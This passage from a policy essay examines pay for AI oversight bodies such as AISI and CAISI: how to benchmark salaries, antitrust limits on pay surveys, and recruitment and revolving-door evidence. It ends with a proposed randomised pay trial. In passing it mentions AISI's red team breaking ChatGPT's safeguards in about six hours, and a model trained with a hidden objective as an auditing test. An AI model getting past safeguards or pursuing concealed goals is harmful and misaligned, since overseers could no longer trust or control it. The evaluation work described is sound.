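A more common worry is that when the oversight body raises pay, the labs will respond to keep their staff, which will push up the benchmark and force the body to raise pay again. Suppose the labs add $100 to their own pay for every $1,000 that the body adds. If public pay is set 40 per cent below lab pay, that $100 adds $60 to public pay, which leads to another $3.60, and so on. Public pay rises by about $1,064 in total. Each raise would be larger than the last only if the labs added more than $1,667 for every $1,000, and companies with thousands of employees have no reason to react so strongly to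 a body with 100.

Oversight bodies could create a stronger cycle by benchmarking their pay against each other. If AISI used METR as a comparator, METR used CAISI, and CAISI used AISI, a raise at one could lead to raises at the other two without any change at the labs. The commission should therefore exclude any employer that uses a public AI body's pay to set its own.

To make the benchmark easier to check, the commission should publish its comparators, job descriptions and formula before it collects the data, and change them only at fixed reviews. This could help a lab manipulate the result, because it would know exactly which jobs count. But labs could probably guess most of that anyway, whereas the public could not.

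### Limits on sharing pay data

Competition law restricts how the commission can collect and publish its data. Employers that know what their rivals pay can hold wages down without agreeing to do so. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a US appeals court let an employee pursue a claim that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had kept salaries low by exchanging detailed pay information. In 2025 Britain's competition authority fined four sports broadcasters a total of more than £4 million for sharing information about freelancers' pay.

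American regulators used to publish conditions under which they would not normally challenge a pay survey in health care, and employers in many other industries followed them too. An independent third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five employers, none of which could supply more than 25 per cent of the weighted data. The regulators withdrew this guidance in 2023, and they warned in their January 2025 guidelines that sharing pay data can be illegal even through a third party.

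The old conditions are still a sensible minimum. A survey of three labs would fail them because they require at least five employers. A survey of three labs and four technology firms would pass, with each employer supplying one-seventh of the data. Competition law is therefore another reason to prefer the broader set.

A legal duty to report pay to the commission would carry less antitrust risk than a voluntary survey, because the companies would give their data to a public authority instead of to each other. The commission would still have to limit what it publishes to combined figures. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety, but the exception might not cover pay, so the law would need to mention pay surveys explicitly.

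A private self-regulatory body would need the most care, because lab executives could sit on its board and lab employees could work on its committees. None of them should see another company's pay data. The supervising agency could run the survey and give the body only the final benchmark for each job.

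## Testing whether higher pay improves oversight

An oversight body that raises pay hopes to hire better people, keep them longer and make them less anxious to please a future employer. To find out whether this has happened, it needs to start keeping records a year or two before the rise so that it can compare results from before and after.

### What to record, and how each measure can mislead

The share of job offers that candidates accept can fall even when a pay rise is working. Suppose an institute makes ten offers at £145,000, mostly to university researchers, and eight accept. When it raises the salary to £224,000, it also attracts candidates who have offers from AI companies, and five in ten accept. The institute has probably hired better people, although its acceptance rate has dropped from 80 to 50 per cent. In a formal model from *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan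 and Rossi, 2013), higher pay makes each existing applicant more likely to accept but also attracts applicants with better alternatives, so the overall acceptance rate can rise or fall.

The measured time to fill a post depends on the start and end dates used. Measuring only to the job offer, for example, leaves out the wait for security vetting. A body can also fill posts quickly by lowering its standards. The EU AI Office had reached 89 per cent of its staffing goal by late 2025 while paying far less than AISI, but that figure doesn't show whether it hired the people it wanted.

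The best measure of applicant quality is a supervised work test, kept the same before and after the pay rise and marked by people who don't know what salary each applicant saw. Supervision matters because a take-home test now partly measures which AI model the applicant used. The number of applicants who pass is more useful than the average result, because higher pay can attract weak applicants as well as strong ones. If 5 of 50 applicants pass before the rise and 12 of 200 pass after it, the pass rate falls from 10 to 6 per cent, but the regulator has more than twice as many good applicants to choose from.

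A body of 100 people has too few departures to show quickly whether a pay rise has improved retention. If 15 people leave in the year before the rise and 10 in the year after, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. A body that recruits people for two-year terms will also have many departures by design. It helps to record where each departing person is going, what they will earn there, which companies' models they tested in their last year, and whether managers wanted them to stay.

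Where staff go when they leave is also hard to interpret. Someone who joins a lab may take knowledge of the oversight body's secret tests with them, or may improve the lab's own testing. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group, tracks AI companies that have hired senior officials from the Biden administration. Such a list can show that officials move to AI companies, but not what share of them do, because it leaves out everyone who stayed.

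The most direct measure of oversight is whether findings against labs hold up. A testing body's findings hold up if the lab or another evaluator can reproduce the flaw. A regulator's decisions must also survive appeal. But a timid team can get a perfect score by reporting only the flaws it is sure of.

The number of flaws a regulator finds is also a poor measure of whether higher pay improves oversight. According to The New York Times, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so the share of models in which it finds them can't rise. The time it takes to break a model's safeguards is hard to interpret too. AISI's red team got past those on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. If next year's team needs sixty hours for next year's model, the cause could be a safer model or a less skilled team.

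A fairer test would use a model with deliberately planted flaws. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it, and three succeeded. An oversight body could give the same altered model to staff hired before the pay rise and staff hired after it. This would measure their skill at finding problems, but not their willingness to report them when doing so would anger the company.

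Some of the most valuable work won't show up in any yearly figure. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, mentions Frances Kelsey, the medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration who rejected the application to sell thalidomide. Until doctors discovered that the drug caused birth defects, Kelsey's decision would have looked like a delay to a popular product.

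### Who applies when the pay is higher

The best evidence on recruitment comes from Mexico. In 2011 the government set out to hire 350 agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities and report which public services were missing. It advertised the jobs in 106 places, randomly offering either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month in each. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and commitment to public service.

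Applicants who saw the higher wage scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the reasoning test, about half a point out of twelve. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs. They also scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service motivation, although fewer of them had done charity work in the past year. The higher wage attracted 26 per cent more applicants, but that difference could be due to chance.

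Of the candidates selected at the lower wage, 42.9 per cent took the job, compared with 58 per cent at the higher wage. Most of the gain came from a fall of more than 13 percentage points in the share of candidates whom recruiters couldn't reach. Outright refusals fell by less than 2 points. An oversight body that counted only refusals would miss most of an effect like this, so it should also record who stops answering.

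Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that each 1 per cent increase in the wage raised the supply of recruits by about 2 per cent, taking applications and acceptances together. By that estimate, raising AISI's top salary by 54 per cent, from £145,000 to £224,000, would roughly double the supply of recruits.

There is little reason to trust that calculation. The average Mexican applicant had last earned 4,276 pesos, which is between the two wages on offer, and only 14 per cent had a job when they applied. AI engineers usually have jobs, and both of the AISI salaries are far below what the labs pay. In a simplified version of the model, a person takes the public job if:

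public pay + value of serving the public ≥ pay elsewhere

An engineer who could earn $500,000 at a lab would take AISI's current maximum pay of about $194,000 only if they valued public service at $306,000 a year or more. If AISI paid $300,000, they would have to value it at $200,000 or more. The raise would attract engineers who value public service at between $200,000 and $306,000 a year, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

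In the model, higher pay lowers average commitment if commitment is unrelated to ability, because it brings in people who care less about the work. The average can rise if the most committed people also have the best-paid alternatives. (Strictly, their outside pay has to rise by more than a dollar for each extra dollar they would give up to do the work.) The Mexican results fit this second case. It is plausible for AI too, since many safety researchers at the labs are both very well paid and there for the mission, but that is a guess.

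*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) describes an experiment in Uganda that gives more reason to worry. It was run with BRAC, a large development organisation that was recruiting women as part-time health promoters to visit households, give health advice, and sell medicines and household goods for a small profit. Earnings varied enormously, so the recruitment leaflets could give different figures for the same job. Some women read that they could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), others up to 30,000, and others at least 7,000.

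The high figure attracted 36 per cent more applicants, but women who had already volunteered in health work were less likely to apply when they saw it. A separate group of women answered questions about the job without applying. In the comparison group, 40.3 per cent thought the job put making money ahead of social goals, and the high-pay leaflet raised that share by 6.9 percentage points.

The women hired through the high-pay leaflets also did worse. *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that they were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. That implies about a third of them quit, compared with a fifth of the low-pay group. They also performed fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers. Some may have quit because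 they earned less than they expected, which is less likely to happen with a fixed salary.

Deserranno's explanation is that people who know little about a job use the pay to guess what it is like. This is less of a risk for AISI because specialists can read its research. It would be more of a risk for a new, unknown regulator, especially if its first advert led with a salary of $300,000. BRAC now emphasises volunteering more and money less when it recruits. An AI regulator could likewise start its adverts with its powers and the problems it works on.

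Good selection can also help. Ashraf et al. (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, ran an experiment during Zambia's national recruitment drive for a new health post, in which some adverts stressed career prospects. These adverts attracted less public-spirited applicants on average, but the ablest of them were as public-spirited as anyone, and they got the jobs. They then performed better than those recruited through the other adverts. The experiment varied career prospects rather than pay, but it suggests that a few unsuitable applicants do little harm if a testing body can recognise them.

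The Mexican study can't show whether abler recruits did better work, because, as J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* points out, it didn't follow them into the job. Higher pay may also fail to improve the work of existing staff. *Double for Nothing?* (2018), by de Ree, Muralidharan, Pradhan and Rogers, reports a randomised trial in 360 Indonesian schools that tested the effect of doubling teachers' base pay. The teachers were more satisfied and took fewer second jobs, but their pupils didn't learn more. If AI testers are similar, higher pay would have to improve oversight by changing who joins and who stays, which could take years.

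### When officials can move to the industry

Much of the research on regulators who leave for the companies they oversee comes from finance. For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. Of those who started in 1988, 88 per cent stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. The method may exaggerate the decline, since someone who spent a year at a regulator in 1988 might leave that job off a later CV.

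In these data, the best-educated regulators left soonest, and more regulators moved to private jobs during booms. AI oversight bodies face both problems, because the labs are booming and want the most qualified people. But a boom raises both private pay and the number of private jobs, so the data can't show how many departures a higher public salary would prevent.

Lucca and colleagues also looked for signs that regulators go easy on banks in the hope of a job. They found that when enforcement was intense, more people left regulators for banks and more joined regulators. If regulators were going easy on banks to get jobs, fewer should have left at those times. The результат fits a different theory, in which regulators become valuable to banks by learning complicated rules and how to enforce them. But the study compared states and years, so it would not detect an examiner who was lenient towards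 one future employer.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found more worrying evidence that some US officials hold down their pay to avoid restrictions on their next job. For a year after leaving, officials whose basic pay reached 86.5 per cent of Level II of the Executive Schedule can't contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer, or represent or advise foreign entities. In payroll records from 2004 to 2021, 33 agencies had suspiciously many salaries just below that threshold. An estimated 49 per cent of staff in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up an average of $6,400 each.

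The best evidence that they were protecting future jobs comes from the SEC, which was exempt from the rule until 2013. Salaries there began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff reacted the same way to a similar limit on lobbying.

The clearest link to enforcement also comes from the SEC. Once the restriction applied, attorneys above the threshold had worse job options outside the agency, and they increased their enforcement activity. Agencies with clustered salaries issued fewer rules, and their rules cost companies less to follow, but those agencies differ from others in many ways.

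The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. In a draft from three months earlier, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that 31 per cent of staff responded and gave up $11,000. They also estimated that leniency would increase by 1.3 per cent if Congress abolished the restrictions, but Drexel LeBow's university summary of the research, *Closing the Revolving Door*, puts the increase at almost 3 per cent.

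The two studies don't necessarily conflict. An official could build a reputation on a few tough, visible cases and still go easy on a likely employer in others. A lab might well want to hire the tester who found its worst flaw, but it has less reason to hire one who delayed its most profitable product. Neither study tested whether paying regulators more makes them tougher.

In the United States, the pay threshold for the one-year restriction is now $197,200, according to FEDweek, the same figure as the General Schedule ceiling. A tester on the ordinary scale never reaches the threshold, because the ceiling includes the supplement for local labour costs, which doesn't count towards the threshold. A tester with basic pay of $300,000 would be well above it, so paying testers at the benchmark would make them subject to the restriction unless the agency paid the extra money as a bonus.

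The restriction would matter to a tester who wanted to manage a lab's dealings with CAISI, but it would hardly affect one who wanted to build models, because former officials may still work for the company and give advice behind the scenes. A ban on joining any lab would be much stricter. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports a warning from Lucca and colleagues that limits on moving could make it harder to attract and keep talented regulators. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, extending the American restriction to two years reduces the supply of recruits by only 0.13 per cent, but that estimate covers the whole federal government, where few people have offers from AI labs.

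Companies seem to value recently departed officials for what they know. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, examined the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 firms. At more than half of the firms, at least one of these people had worked in a federal agency. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left within the past two years. If an AI regulator keeps its tests secret, a tester's knowledge would be worth most to a lab in the first months after the tester leaves, which is an argument for changing the tests often.

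### Is pay the main obstacle?

Some of the people closest to the problem give other factors as much weight as pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, mentioned the pay gap when he testified to Congress but didn't ask for a higher pay ceiling. FedScoop reports that he wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", and that he said this and the testing work would take resources. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years.

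A comparison of CAISI and AISI supports this view. Their highest ordinary salaries are almost identical, yet AISI has more than three times as many staff, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI couldn't afford a team that size even if enough people wanted to join, and the same salary compares better with London pay than with American pay. Still, AISI shows that a government can build a respected testing team without a higher maximum salary than CAISI's if it provides money, computing power and a stable place in government.

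These bodies probably lose some candidates by hiring slowly. Three to four weeks after the exam, recruiters in Mexico tried to contact the people they had selected and couldn't reach 32 per cent of them. Security vetting can take much longer, and a lab can make an offer in the meantime. Gardhouse and colleagues blame the EU AI Office's recruitment trouble on slow procedures as well as pay.

The work staff can do also matters. AISI gets early access to models, but The New York Times reports that its researchers aren't told how companies train the leading ones. Someone who wants to study how training makes a model deceptive may have to work at one of those companies, whatever AISI pays.

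Political uncertainty is a particular problem for CAISI, which lost two directors in quick succession. A higher salary is worth less to a candidate who doubts the job will last.

Some people join AISI even though it means giving up money. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs it, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right. An investor can afford such a choice more easily than most engineers can, but AISI's "tour of duty" recruits made a similar one.

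An older survey also suggests that the nature of the work matters. In 2020 Aiken, Kagan and Page, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published a survey of AI professionals in American companies. Most were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, and they were more willing when the project was humanitarian. But the questions were about projects, not about moving to a government job at a third of the pay, and lab salaries have risen greatly since then.

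Supporters of higher pay can reply that money makes up for other drawbacks, and the Mexican experiment gives them some support. Among the candidates whom recruiters reached, about 80 per cent accepted a job within 100 kilometres of home at either wage. When the job was more than 200 kilometres away, acceptance fell to 25 per cent at the lower wage but stayed around 80 per cent at the higher one. An engineer might similarly put up with six months of vetting for a better salary. But higher pay can't supply missing information about a model, and even good staff could do very little at a body without computing power.

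Pay seems to be one serious obstacle among several, and probably not the first one to fix at CAISI, because its budget is so small. A pay rise is more likely to improve oversight at AISI, which already has money and early access to models.

### A trial that could separate the two views

Comparing existing employers can't show whether higher pay improves oversight, because those that pay more also differ in other ways. For example, METR pays far more than AISI but is free of civil service hiring rules. A trial would have to change pay and other conditions separately.

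AISI could list 860 people qualified for the same kind of post, such as a research engineer who tests safeguards, randomly divide them into four equal groups, and invite them all to apply. The invitations would offer two groups "at least £145,000" and the other two £224,000. At each salary, one group would get the usual terms, and the other would get a promise of a decision within six weeks, subject to vetting, and a guaranteed computing budget.

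The main result would be the share of each group that applies and passes a supervised work test. These invented figures show what the two views predict, and what would happen if neither change had much effect without the other.

| Invitation | Pay is the main obstacle | Other conditions are | Both need to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| £145,000, usual terms | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| £224,000, usual terms | 10% | 6% | 6% |
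| £145,000, better terms | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| £224,000, better terms | 11% | 11% | 15% |

With 430 people on each side of a comparison, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. In the case shown in the last column, it would detect the extra effect of combining the two changes only about 60 per cent of the time.

AI specialists talk to each other, and those who learned that a colleague had been offered more might refuse to apply. The Mexican programme avoided this by showing everyone in a town the same wage. AISI could assign whole research teams, rather than individuals, to each pay group, although it would then need to invite more people.

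Everyone hired should receive £224,000, including those whose invitations said "at least £145,000", who would learn of the higher salary after they accepted. This avoids paying colleagues different amounts for the same work, and means that any later difference in performance comes from who applied. For 20 recruits, the higher salary would cost about £1.6 million a year more than the lower one. AISI could also make a second offer at the higher salary to anyone who turned down the lower one, as happened in Mexico, which would show directly whether they declined because of the pay.

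After a year, AISI could test the recruits on models with planted flaws, and after two years it could count how many had stayed. With twenty people, the trial could detect only a very large difference, so several oversight bodies would have to run the same trial and pool their results.

The trial can't vary model access or political stability, because everyone in the institute shares them. AISI could study these by showing specialists pairs of hypothetical jobs that differ in salary, model access and contract length, and asking which they would take. Specialists may understate how much salary matters to them, but comparing their answers with how people respond to the trial's real offers would give some idea of by how much.

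AISI should publish its decision rule before sending the invitations. For example, it might commit to spending the next £1.6 million on vetting staff and computing if better terms raise the share of good applicants by five percentage points and higher pay raises it by less than two points.
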